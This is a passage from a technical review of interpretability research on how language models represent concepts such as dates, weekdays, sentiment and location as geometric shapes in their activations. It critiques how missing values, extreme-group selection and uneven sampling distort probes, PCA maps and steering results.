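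Years in GPT-2 small failed the test when distance was the plain difference between years. Modell and colleagues then measured distance on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year the model was released, and the correlation reached 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. Both scales put the years in the same order, so rank correlation along the curve can't distinguish them. The new scale is plausible, since people write more about recent years, but the researchers adopted it after the first one had failed on the same activations. Testing it on another model, with that model's release date, would give more independent evidence.

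### Comparing activations with output probabilities

The distances discussed so far come from outside the model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the geometry of a model's activations with that of its answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday, and grouped the prompts by correct answer. Within each group, they averaged the layer 28 activations and, separately, the output probabilities. They then fitted one smooth curve through the average activations and another through the average output probabilities.

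They compared two sets of output probabilities, p and q, using the Hellinger distance, which is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2. It is 0 when p and q are identical and 1 when no answer has a nonzero probability in both. The table shows how strongly distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve.

| Answers | Prompts | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
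|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

If the points were evenly spaced on a flat circle, the straight-line distances between them would correlate with the distances along the circle at about 0.98. The much lower correlation for months suggests that their loop bends through extra dimensions or that the months are unevenly spaced along it.

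The two values of 0.999 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers used the known order of the letters and ages to place each centroid along the curve. Suppose the 24 letter centroids were all equally far apart, so that the activations had no alphabetical structure. A curve through them in alphabetical order would still have about the same length between each letter and the next, so its distance from C to F would be about three times its distance from C to D. The same would be true of a second curve fitted through the outputs in that order, so the two sets of distances would correlate almost perfectly. Straight-line distances don't have this problem because they don't depend on the order used to fit the curve.

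Noise has a similar effect, because it lengthens every step between neighbouring centroids. This matters for the letters, where each centroid averages only two prompts. A useful control would be to shuffle the letters, refit both curves in the shuffled order and measure how far the correlation falls. Wurgaft and colleagues left out pairs of points that would have inflated the correlation because they lay on the same path between two centroids, but this doesn't remove the effect of a shared order. For weekdays and months, they calculated each centroid's place on the activation curve from its angle in the first two principal components, so the circular order came from the activations.

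The number of pairs can also be misleading here. For weekdays, the researchers added four points along the path between each pair of centroids, which gave 91 points in total and several thousand pairs of points, all computed from seven centroids.

### Moving activations along the curve

Activations and outputs could correlate because both reflect the question in the prompt, even if the model never used the shape of the activations. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore changed the activations and observed the outputs. For each pair of answers, they moved the last token's activation from one answer's centroid to the other's in 50 steps, once along the fitted curve and once in a straight line, and averaged the results over 16 prompts.

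Along the curve from Monday to Friday, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plainer account of the experiment, reports that some of the tokens predicted along the straight line weren't days of the week.

The researchers also measured how far each set of outputs was from the output curve, summed over the whole path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the activation curve and 0.93 along a straight line. For ages, the totals were 5.21 and 13.49. On average, following the activation curve reduced the total by a factor of 2.8.

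Some of this success follows from the method, since the curve passes exactly through the centroids for the days in between. At the Wednesday centroid, we would expect the model to answer Wednesday. Steering along the curve also changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, so the choice of path may not explain all of the difference in results.

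In the reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line between the two centroids. The search didn't use the activation curve, and many different activations could in principle give the same output, but the paths it found still bent towards the activation curve. They measured the match with an R² that is 1 when a path lies exactly on that curve.

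| Answers | Path found from the outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The interventions show that changing the activation at this layer and token changes the answer, and that the route between two centroids affects the answers along the way. Tiblias and colleagues had weaker evidence. Adding noise to the directions that SMDS found made the model less accurate, while the same noise in a small set of random directions had no detectable effect. This shows that the directions matter, but noise can't show whether the shape within them does. Neither kind of intervention tests whether the model's distances agree with those of the calendar or of human raters, which is what a correlation with conceptual distance measures.

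Valence and arousal form a plane, and the closest experiment to this by Wurgaft and colleagues used a 5 × 5 grid. They assigned 25 unrelated nouns to the squares and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. Distances along a fitted surface had a correlation of 0.99 with the corresponding output distances, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Steering in one direction across the surface moved the predicted words along a row or column, with little movement in the other direction. As with letters, the researchers used the known grid positions to fit the surface.

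In all these language-model tasks, the model's next word is a value of the concept. The next word of a sad story, however, is rarely "sad", so the next-word probabilities don't directly provide a distance between emotions. A researcher could ask the model to rate the emotion after each story, but the output geometry would then also depend on the rating question.

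## What missing values do to the conclusions

The comparisons in the previous section use only values that the dataset contains. So a curve can look straight if the dataset lacks values from the middle of the curve, and a loop can look open if values from one stretch are missing. Missing values also change how accurate a probe appears to be.

### Datasets with only extremes

Researchers often keep only the most extreme texts, such as glowing and scathing reviews, as do some of the emotion studies in a later section. This is sensible for testing whether a model represents sentiment at all, because a large difference between two groups stands out from nuisance variation even with few texts. But two groups give only two centroids, and any two points lie on a straight line, so they can't show whether the centroids for intermediate values would lie on that line too.

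To detect a bend, the researcher needs at least one more group in between. Let a be the vector from the negative centroid to the neutral one, and b the vector from the neutral centroid to the positive one. If the three centroids lie on a straight line in that order, the angle between a and b is 0°. For the parabola f(z) = (z, z²) with groups at z = −1, 0 and 1, a is (1, −1) and b is (1, 1), so the angle is 90°.

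Lyngbaek and colleagues added a neutral group to their study of sentence embeddings. They counted a sentence as positive if its human valence rating was at least one standard deviation above the average for its corpus, as negative if it was at least one below, and as neutral otherwise. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the sentences are neutral. The labels are relative to the corpus average, so some mildly pleasant sentences count as neutral in a corpus of mostly cheerful sentences.

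Besides EmoBank and the Facebook posts, the data included Fiction4, a collection of 6,300 sentences and lines of verse by Sylvia Plath, Ernest Hemingway, H.C. Andersen and the writers of Danish hymns. The neutral centroid did not lie on the line between the other two. When plotted, the Fiction4 sentences formed the bent band that gives the paper its title.

Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lyngbaek and colleagues report that the vector from negative to positive was closer in direction to each of the two shorter vectors than they were to each other. Within one corpus, this is true of any bent line, because the long vector is the sum of the two shorter ones and its direction lies between theirs. They also defined the vertical axis of their plot as the direction in which the neutral centroid leaves the line, so the plot was bound to show some bend. The angle between the two shorter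 vectors is more informative because it would be 0° on a straight line.

Genre could have caused the bend. If more of the neutral sentences come from Hemingway's prose and more of the positive ones from hymns, the neutral centroid moves in whatever direction separates prose from hymns. Repeating the analysis within each genre would test this. Sampling noise probably didn't cause the bend, because in a corpus of this size even the smaller groups would have about 1,000 sentences each. Three centroids can't show whether the representation curves smoothly or turns a corner, so the researcher would need more levels of valence.

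### The bend and the scores

The bend did little harm to the sentiment scores. For each corpus, Lyngbaek and colleagues took the direction from the negative centroid to the positive one and used it to score every sentence in all three corpora, including neutral sentences. The table shows the rank correlations between these scores and human ratings.

| Direction from | Tested on Fiction4 | Tested on EmoBank | Tested on Facebook |
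|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| EmoBank | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

A direction from literature and hymns, some of them in Danish and more than 200 years old, ranked Facebook posts almost as well as a direction from the posts themselves. The figures on the diagonal use the same sentences for fitting and testing, but using separate sentences changed the correlations by at most 0.02. The results varied more within the corpora. The Fiction4 and EmoBank directions did worst on EmoBank's travel guides (0.56 and 0.58), and the Facebook direction did worst on EmoBank's essays (0.55).

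For comparison, a sentiment model that other researchers trained on tweets reached 0.74 on Facebook but only 0.60 on Fiction4. All three directions came from one embedding model, which its makers trained to recognise sentences with similar meanings, so we can't assume that directions from a chatbot's activations would transfer equally well.

### How the range of values changes a correlation

Lyngbaek and colleagues used extreme sentences to find the direction but tested it on all the sentences. Testing it only on the extreme ones would have raised the correlations without improving the method.

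Let x be the human rating and y the probe's score, and suppose that y is a linear function of x plus noise. If both have a standard deviation of 1 over the full range of texts and their correlation is r, then x contributes r² to the variance of y and noise contributes the remaining 1 − r². Now let u be the standard deviation of x in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the full range, as in *Direct Selection*. In the sample, x contributes u²r² and the noise still contributes 1 − r². The correlation in the sample is therefore

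r′ = ur / √(u²r² + 1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.70 falls to 0.44 if the sample has half the full spread of ratings, and rises to 0.83 if extreme texts increase the spread by half. If the ratings follow a bell curve and the researcher keeps only texts more than one standard deviation from the average, the sample's spread is about 1.59 times the full spread. The last column of this table uses that value for u.

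| Correlation over the full range | Spread halved | Spread raised by half | Only texts beyond one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

If the researcher keeps only the neutral texts, those within one standard deviation of the mean, u is about 0.54 and the correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.47. The same probe on the same corpus can therefore have a correlation of 0.47, 0.70 or 0.84, depending on which texts the researcher includes.

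Psychologists call selecting high and low scorers the extreme groups approach. They often use it because it makes a real relationship easier to detect, but Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, warned that researchers often overlook its drawbacks. Preacher (2015) explains that selecting extremes inflates correlations and R², especially for correlations near 0.5, but leaves the regression slope unbiased. A study that has to use extreme texts should therefore also report the slope, which is how much the probe's score rises per unit of valence.

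A researcher who knows the full spread can also estimate the full-range correlation from the sample. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* gives the formula, Thorndike Case 2, which reverses the calculation above. The correction requires the relationship to be linear and equally accurate in both ranges, a condition that the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/rest* also states. Sentiment may not meet this condition. If a probe is less accurate on neutral texts than on extreme ones, the corrected correlation will be too high, because the formula treats the missing texts as equally easy.

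### Changing the comparison texts

A researcher looking for a "depression direction" has to compare depressive texts with something else, such as happy texts, texts about ordinary life or texts in which someone denies having symptoms. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, tested how much this choice affects the result.

A conceptor is a filter that keeps some directions in the activations more strongly than others. The researcher subtracts the average activation, computes the covariance matrix R, which describes how the remaining numbers vary together, and sets

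C = R(R + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. A direction along which the activations have variance v keeps a share v/(v + λ) of its length. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% and one with variance 1/9 keeps 10%.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues prove that a conceptor fitted only to two centroids keeps exactly one direction, the line between them. This is true however the model represents the concept. Any other direction has to come from differences among the texts within each group.

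For the comparison, the researchers wrote sentences on 24 topics for each of three concepts and varied the contrast within each topic. For example, "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal" has three counterparts: the hobbies bring excitement and delight (flourishing), are about as interesting as before (ordinary functioning), or "have not lost their ordinary appeal" (explicit absence). A positive sentence about a film is contrasted with a negative one, a plain description of watching the film, and a statement of having no strong feelings about it.

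They fitted each filter on some groups of topics and tested it on others. If δ is the difference between the two centroids in the test topics and M is the filter, the score is

1 − ‖Mδ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

which is 100% if the filter leaves the difference unchanged. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, first for the line between the centroids and then for a conceptor with ten directions.

| Concept | Comparison texts | One line | Ten directions |
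|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Flourishing | 23% | 67% |
| Depression | Ordinary functioning | 35% | 68% |
| Depression | Explicit absence | 80% | 84% |
| Sentiment | Negative | 24% | 26% |
| Sentiment | Plain description | 53% | 63% |
| Sentiment | No strong feelings | 88% | 89% |

Someone who compared depression only with its explicit absence might conclude that a single direction captures most of the concept. When depression is compared with flourishing, the same method captures only about 23% of the difference. These estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the 23% runs from 8% to 55%), but replacing flourishing with explicit absence narrowed the gap between the two methods in four of the five models.

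The wording may explain much of this. A sentence that denies a symptom can differ from one that reports it by little more than the word "not", and "no strong feelings" can be added to almost any topic. If so, the centroids differ in similar ways across topics, and a single direction transfers well because it detects the shared phrase. Happy sentences about sleep and about hobbies have less wording in common. A high score for a single direction would then reflect the comparison texts more than depression.

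The ten-direction filter scored higher than the line in 44 of 45 combinations of model, concept and comparison. The exception was sentiment with negative comparison texts in OLMo, where the line scored 19% and the ten-direction filter scored 4%. The directions along which texts vary most do not always separate the two groups.

### A year without December and January

A missing stretch can also change whether a shape looks open or closed. Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly on a circle, but the texts are gardening columns that skip December and January. The remaining ten months form a 270° arc from February to November. The fill distance is only one month, which is too small to indicate that the circle now looks open.

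The gap has a large effect on geodesic distance. With all twelve months, the shortest route from November to February goes through December and January and is 1.55 long. Without those two months, the route found by a method that links each month to its two nearest neighbours goes back through the summer and is 4.59 long. The researcher would conclude that November and February are about as far apart as two months can be, although they are three months apart on the calendar.

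In straight-line distance, November is as close to February as May is, which suggests that the ends of the arc curve towards each other. But the ten months could sit in the same places on an open horseshoe, so only texts about December and January can show whether the curve closes. It might not, because the model could represent the new year as a sharp break.

The gap also makes it harder to tell candidate shapes apart, because only pairs of dates more than half a year apart clearly distinguish a circle from a semicircle. Leaving out December and January reduces the pairs of months more than six months apart in calendar order from 15 of 66 (23%) to 6 of 45 (13%), and the lost pairs include the most useful one, January and December.

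With a shorter stretch of months, the researcher may not see a curve. The line from June to August has a length of 1, and July lies only 0.13 away from it. Nuisance variation could easily hide such a small bend, so a study of summer texts might report that months lie on a straight line.

### Withholding values on purpose

A researcher can measure the effect of missing values by leaving some values out of the probe's training set and checking whether the result still holds for them. The usual random split between training and test texts is too easy a test. If the dataset contains hundreds of French towns, some will land in the training set, and the probe can place a test town by its resemblance to nearby towns it was trained on.

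In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and news stories. For a harder split, they withheld whole blocks from training, such as one country, one American state or one decade. Accuracy fell, particularly for places, but remained better than chance. The probes tended to put a withheld country or state in roughly the right direction relative to the others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it to latitude and longitude.

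Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues later extended the idea to depression, a concept without coordinates. They divided it into fourteen facets, such as sleep, appetite and hopelessness, and withheld one at a time. For each withheld facet, they measured how much of the difference between symptom and non-symptom texts lay within 20 directions fitted to the other thirteen. The share averaged 92% in Qwen 2.5 3B but only 30% in OLMo 3 7B. A study of OLMo whose data lacked one facet could therefore miss most of how the model represents that facet.

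*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that withholds some of a concept's values when fitting each method. It covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each value, such as "lion" or "Egypt", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in that word, and the researchers recorded a model's activation just before it. For the first four concepts, they fitted every method five times without a whole category, such as birds, and five times without random members of all categories. For days and years, they withheld random values.

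The benchmark tests a fitted shape by picking points from it at random and moving the model's activations towards those points while the model answers unrelated prompts. Another language model then scores the answers. A good shape should produce only text about the concept (like precision) and cover many of the concept's values (like recall). The benchmark combines these two scores with scores for fluency and for following the instructions into one number from 0 to 2.

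The best methods for the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, fitted an affine subspace. This is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat sheet that doesn't have to pass through zero:

{Lq + b}

where b is the average activation for the concept, the columns of L are the directions of the sheet and q can be any list of coefficients. These methods scored 1.54 to 1.59, while single directions scored 0.68 and 1.04. Much of the advantage came from b. Sampling around the average in all directions, without fitting L, still scored 1.39 in this model, although it did much worse in the three others.

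An affine subspace extends beyond the data, so it can include values that the researcher withheld. Steering with points from the affine subspaces for animals produced between 60 and 72 mentions of animals that were not in the training data, compared with 41 and 6 for the two single-direction methods. But this count doesn't isolate the effect of withholding. The full list has only 30 animals and contains neither cats nor dogs, so some animals would be unseen even if nothing had been withheld. Steering a model towards animals in general may also be enough for it to mention a dog, even if the subspace misses the model's representation of dogs. A more specific test would be to withhold all birds, steer with points from the subspace, and compare how often the model mentions birds with the result for points sampled in random directions around the same average.

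The results for days allow a more direct comparison, because Appapogu and colleagues fitted a closed curve both with and without missing days.

| Model | Curve, all seven days | Curve, some days missing | Affine subspaces, some days missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.93 | 1.84 | 1.76 to 1.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.75 to 1.81 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.73 | 1.64 | 1.70 to 1.72 |

The curve beats every affine method in two of the three models when it has all seven days, but in none when days are missing, although it then ties with the best one in Gemma-3-27B. The losses are small, perhaps because the method is already given the order of the days and the fact that the week forms a loop, so it can draw a reasonable path across a gap. Without that information, it would have the same problem as the gardening columns. Asking the model to include the concept also scored higher than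 the complete curve in Llama and Qwen.

*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, presented at ICML in 2026, also uses affine subspaces for concepts with many values and evaluates them by precision and recall. Recall matters here because a subspace that produces only mammals could have perfect precision as a representation of animals. But recall can reveal a missing value only if that value is on the list the researcher checks against, so it will look complete if the fitting data and the list have the same gap.

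### True statements with "not" in them

A dataset can contain every value of the concept and still lack some combinations of those values with other properties. For example, researchers looking for a truth direction in language models trained probes on true and false statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and some of these probes failed on negated statements such as "Paris is not in Japan".

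Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failure in *Truth is Universal*. They modelled the activation for a statement as

x = m + t·g + t·p·h

where m is the average for the topic, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and h is a second direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation.

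With affirmative statements only, the difference between the true and false centroids is 2(g + h), so the probe can't separate g from h. If g = (1, 0) and h = (0, 1.5), the probe uses the direction (1, 1.5). For negated statements, the difference between the true and false centroids is in the direction g − h = (1, −1.5), whose dot product with the probe's direction is 1 − 2.25 = −1.25. This is negative, so the probe gives true negated statements lower scores than false ones. Adding more affirmative statements wouldn't help, because they all have p = 1.

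Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements makes h cancel, which leaves g. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in several models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Bao and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that some models lack a consistent truth direction, and that consistency under negation is greater in more capable models. Including negated statements therefore makes it possible to find a general direction if the model has one.

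### When a direction from extremes is enough

Researchers who use only extreme texts may not need the full shape. A direction may be enough to rank texts by sentiment or make a chatbot more cheerful. The high transfer between corpora in Lyngbaek and colleagues' study supports this for ranking.

A ranking works only if the score keeps rising along the whole curve from one extreme to the other. The parabola meets this condition because its first coordinate is z. A circular arc meets it if it spans at most 180°, but the arc from February to November spans 270°. February and May have the same score on the line joining that arc's ends, and March has a lower score than both.

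Telling two extremes apart is even easier. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained some classifiers on the single direction that their theory derives from the difference between centroids, and others on the 20 leading directions of the conceptor. The single-direction classifiers were more accurate on new sentences in 25 of 30 comparisons and tied in two. The additional directions preserved more of the activations, but much of what they preserved didn't help separate the groups.

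The case for steering is more mixed. In one experiment the researchers tried to make positive texts more positive and negative texts more negative, by moving each activation further from the midpoint between the groups. The success of a single line depended on how much of the variation along it came from the difference between the groups:

S = (D²/4) / (D²/4 + w)

Here D is the distance between the two centroids and w is the variance within the groups along the line. With D = 4, S is 0.80 if w is 1 and 0.31 if w is 9. In all 25 cases where S was at least one half, the line strengthened both extremes. In the other 35 cases, the line did so 13 times and a filter with 20 directions did so 31 times. The researchers found this pattern after the fact and measured it with a classifier on edited activations, so it may not predict what a model writes.

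In a separate test of written answers, another language model compared steered answers with unsteered ones. It preferred the steered answers 50% of the time with a single-direction conceptor and 47% with the full conceptor. Adding the difference between the centroids reached only 13%, so a single direction was enough here, but the obvious one did poorly. Plain instructions did better than all three methods, at 74%.

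All these tests give higher scores for expressing one extreme more strongly. They don't show whether the model can be steered to a value in between, where the missing texts matter most. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment with number sequences, steering in a straight line went wrong at those intermediate values. A researcher who needs only a ranking can check it by scoring a few dozen intermediate texts left out of the fit. Steering to intermediate values also requires enough of those texts to find where the model represents those values.

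## What uneven sampling does to the conclusions

A dataset's sampling distribution is the share of its examples at each concept value. Most methods count every text equally, so an uneven distribution can distort the results even when the dataset contains every value of the concept. If 80% of the texts in an emotion dataset are joyful, the result mostly describes joy.

### Four values in two dimensions

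Suppose a model represents a pleasant emotion at (1, 0), an unpleasant one at (−1, 0), an activated one at (0, 1) and a calm one at (0, −1). PCA first finds the axis with the most variance, then the perpendicular axis with the most remaining variance. When the average activation is (0, 0), the variance along an axis is the average of the four emotions' squared coordinates on that axis, weighted by each emotion's share of the texts.

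With a quarter of the texts at each value, each axis has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is half the total. With shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the horizontal axis has a variance of 0.8 and the vertical axis 0.2. Because the horizontal axis now accounts for 80% of the variance, a researcher could conclude that the model represents emotion mainly as valence, even though the positions of the four values are the same. An evenly sampled dataset would also give 80% if the model placed the first two emotions at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the researcher can't tell from the percentage alone whether the imbalance is in the model or the dataset.

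PCA itself only shifts and rotates the activations, so a researcher who keeps both axes still sees a square. The distortion appears only after dropping or rescaling an axis. Without the second axis, the activated and calm emotions land on the same point. Real activations also vary with topic, which can take a concept's place on a two-dimensional map. If topic adds a variance of 0.3 along a third axis, the map of the even dataset still shows valence and arousal, which each have a variance of 0.5. In the uneven dataset, valence has a variance of 0.8 and arousal only 0.2, so the map shows valence and topic.

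Rescaling every axis to a variance of 1 is also common. In the uneven dataset, this puts the pleasant emotion 1.12 from the centre and the activated one 2.24. The square becomes a diamond twice as tall as it is wide, and the rare emotions look the most extreme.

### Maps of human populations

Geneticists use PCA to draw maps on which people with similar DNA lie close together. In *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, McVean (2009) showed how these maps depend on the number of people sampled from each population. One of his examples has nine populations in a grid, each exchanging migrants with its neighbours at the same rate. With equal samples, the first two axes reproduced the grid. With unequal samples, the grid was distorted in both the formula and a simulation of 180 genomes, even though migration was unchanged. Nine populations can need up to eight axes, so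 a two-axis map has to leave out some of the differences between them, and the sample sizes influence which ones.

Ma and Amos (2010), in *Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis*, give an example with rescaled axes in which three hypothetical populations are equally related, so a faithful map would be an equilateral triangle. With samples of 5, 10 and 100 people, the two small samples lie far from the centre and the large one lies near it. When a plot keeps all the axes that separate the populations and rescales them as in this example, the squared distance between two populations with sample sizes n₁ and n₂ is 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, whatever their genetic distance. The sides of the triangle are therefore 0.55, 0.46 and 0.33. The formula resembles the one for noisy centroids, but this distortion would remain even if the measurements had no noise.

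McVean thought the only way to avoid the problem was to cut every sample to a similar size. *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* argues that this is not enough, because McVean tested only a symmetrical grid and PCA is accurate only for equal samples from populations spread evenly in all directions. The emotions at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) illustrate the objection, since the first axis favours them even with equal samples. The objection is less serious for research on language models, because the greater distance between those two emotions is a fact about the model, which is what the researcher wants to find. But the first two axes can still omit part of a concept even in a perfectly balanced dataset.

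### Probes that fit the common values

A regression probe minimises the squared error over all texts, so the common values have the most influence on its weights. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, explain what this does to predictions, using tasks such as estimating a person's age from a photograph. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label y for an input x in the training data is

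p_train(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p_train(y)

where p_train(y) is how common the label is. Least-squares regression aims for the average of this distribution, so its predictions lean towards common labels whenever the input leaves some doubt.

Suppose a text with an arousal of 0.2 and a text with an arousal of 0.6 are equally likely to produce a particular activation. If the dataset has equally many texts of each kind, the best prediction for that activation is 0.4. If texts at 0.2 are nine times as common, the best prediction is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the probe will underestimate the arousal of the texts at 0.6 by 0.36 instead of 0.2.

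The average error can hide a probe's poor performance on rare texts. For example, suppose a probe has a mean squared error of 0.04 on 950 common texts and 0.64 on 50 rare ones. It is typically off by 0.2 on the common texts and by 0.8 on the rare ones, which makes it nearly useless for the rare texts. Its overall mean squared error is still only 0.07, compared with 0.34 if both groups counted equally.

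Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, asked models of many sizes "Where is X in the world?" for 39,504 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. Probes predicted locations better in larger models on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink significantly. In a model with a billion parameters, the errors were large in Oceania, South Asia and South America and smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America.

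Godey and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more biased, because the Gini coefficient of the errors, a measure of inequality between countries, rises with model size. This conclusion depends on the measure of inequality. If the errors for two countries fall from 20 and 10 to 15 and 5, the gap stays at 10, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3 and the Gini coefficient also rises.

They attribute the differences to the models' training data. Countries mentioned more often in a sample of one model family's training text tended to have smaller errors, though the correlation was mild and not significant for the smallest model. The probe's own data could also be responsible. Gurnee and Tegmark compiled the list of places from English Wikipedia and acknowledge that it is skewed towards English-speaking countries. Refitting the probe with the same number of places from each country would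 help separate the two explanations. If the gaps remained, the model's representation would be the more likely cause.

Even the error measure can depend on the sampling distribution. Gurnee and Tegmark used a "proximity error", which is the share of all predictions that land closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place does. They chose it because they considered a 500 km error more serious on the American East Coast than in Siberia. But in a region with few places in the dataset, few other predictions can land nearby, so a large miss can still receive a good score.

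### A shifted average

Researchers often subtract the average activation of the whole dataset before they compare directions. Suppose the pleasant and activated emotions each have 40% of the texts, and the unpleasant and calm ones each have 10%. The average is then (0.3, 0.3), rather than (0, 0) as it would be with even sampling, and the angles measured from it change.

| Pair | Angle with equal shares | Angle with unequal shares |
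|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and activated | 90° | 136° |
| Unpleasant and calm | 90° | 64° |
| Pleasant and unpleasant | 180° | 144° |

The two common emotions now look almost opposite and the two rare ones look similar. Straight-line distances between the emotions stay the same, so a researcher can avoid the problem by using the differences between centroids. A researcher can also subtract the average of the centroids, which counts every emotion once. That average still depends on which emotions are on the list, so a list with eight unpleasant emotions and four pleasant ones shifts it toward the unpleasant ones.

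The constant b in a linear probe has a similar weakness, because it depends on the average label of the training texts. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes for release dates without one kind of work, such as books, and tested them on that kind. For the largest Llama 2 model, the proximity error rose from 0.16 to 0.27, where guessing would give 0.5, but the rank correlation remained high. The probe therefore put the works in roughly the right order but at the wrong dates. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this happened because songs, films and books are spread differently over time.

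### Broken routes and shortcuts

Geodesic distances from a nearest-neighbour graph depend on how closely the texts are spaced along the manifold. Suppose the manifold is shaped like a hairpin, with two parallel arms that are 3 long and 0.5 apart, joined at one end by a piece of length 0.5. The two free tips are 6.5 apart along the curve. If 66 texts are spaced evenly along it, 0.1 apart, linking each text to its two nearest neighbours gives the correct distance between the tips.

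Now suppose 61 of the texts lie on one arm in steps of 0.05, while the other five cover the rest of the curve in steps of 0.7. The nearest neighbours of a text on the sparse arm are across the gap, about 0.5 away, and no longer on the same arm. The graph therefore links the two arms, and the estimated distance between the tips falls from 6.5 to 0.5.

Linking all texts closer than a fixed threshold doesn't solve this. A threshold of 0.1 works on the dense arm but leaves the other five texts unconnected. A threshold of 0.7 connects them but also links the two arms to each other. The method works only if the largest step along the curve is smaller than the gap between separate parts of it, so adding texts to the dense arm doesn't help. Modell and his colleagues used the fewest neighbours that kept all their points connected. Under that rule, one sparse stretch can determine the number of neighbours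 for the whole graph.

Using one centroid per value instead of individual texts removes the effect of how many texts each value has, but not the effect of uneven gaps between the values.

### The Manifold Probe

For an ordinary regression probe, the researcher chooses a target in advance, such as the release year. Modell's Manifold Probe finds the targets itself. It searches for features, which are smooth functions q(z) of the concept value that a linear probe can predict well from the activations. One feature of a date could be the year itself, and another could be high in the 1970s and low at all other times.

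To find the first feature, the method chooses q, w and b to minimise

Σᵢ (q(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ q″(z)² dz

The first term is the probe's error, the second penalises large weights and the third penalises sharp bends in q. The method sets λ₁ and λ₂ from the data. It also requires q to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. Without this condition, q could be 0 for every z, which any probe can predict perfectly.

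The method then looks for a second feature that is uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. For each feature qₖ, it uses another regression to find the vector uₖ by which the activations change when the feature rises by 1. Together these give an estimate of the representation, up to a constant:

f(z) ≈ q₁(z)u₁ + q₂(z)u₂ + …

Modell proves that with unlimited data this recovers f exactly if the additive model holds and the rest of the text is independent of the concept value. With real data, the method needs many examples, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models. For smaller datasets, he suggests first reducing the dimension with PCA, but this brings back the effects of uneven sampling on PCA.

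At every layer of Llama 2-7b, the easiest feature to predict on the 29,503 songs, films and books was almost exactly the release year. The method therefore gave about the same R² as a direct probe for the year, but also found further features. Modell took the first five and rotated them so that each was close to zero for most dates. The rotated features roughly picked out decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works.

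He also applied the method to 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Three features were much easier to predict than the rest, and the best of them had a higher R² than latitude or longitude. After he rotated the first 32 features, many of them singled out individual states. A researcher who had probed only for latitude and longitude would have missed these features.

### Why the order of the features depends on the dataset

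Because every feature must have a variance of 1 over the dataset, a feature's R² depends on the sampling distribution. In the example with four emotions, suppose nuisance variation adds 0.5 to the variance along each axis. The R² of a feature is then the variance due to the emotion divided by the sum of that variance and 0.5.

| Share of texts at pleasant, unpleasant, activated, calm | R² of the valence feature | R² of the arousal feature |
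|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

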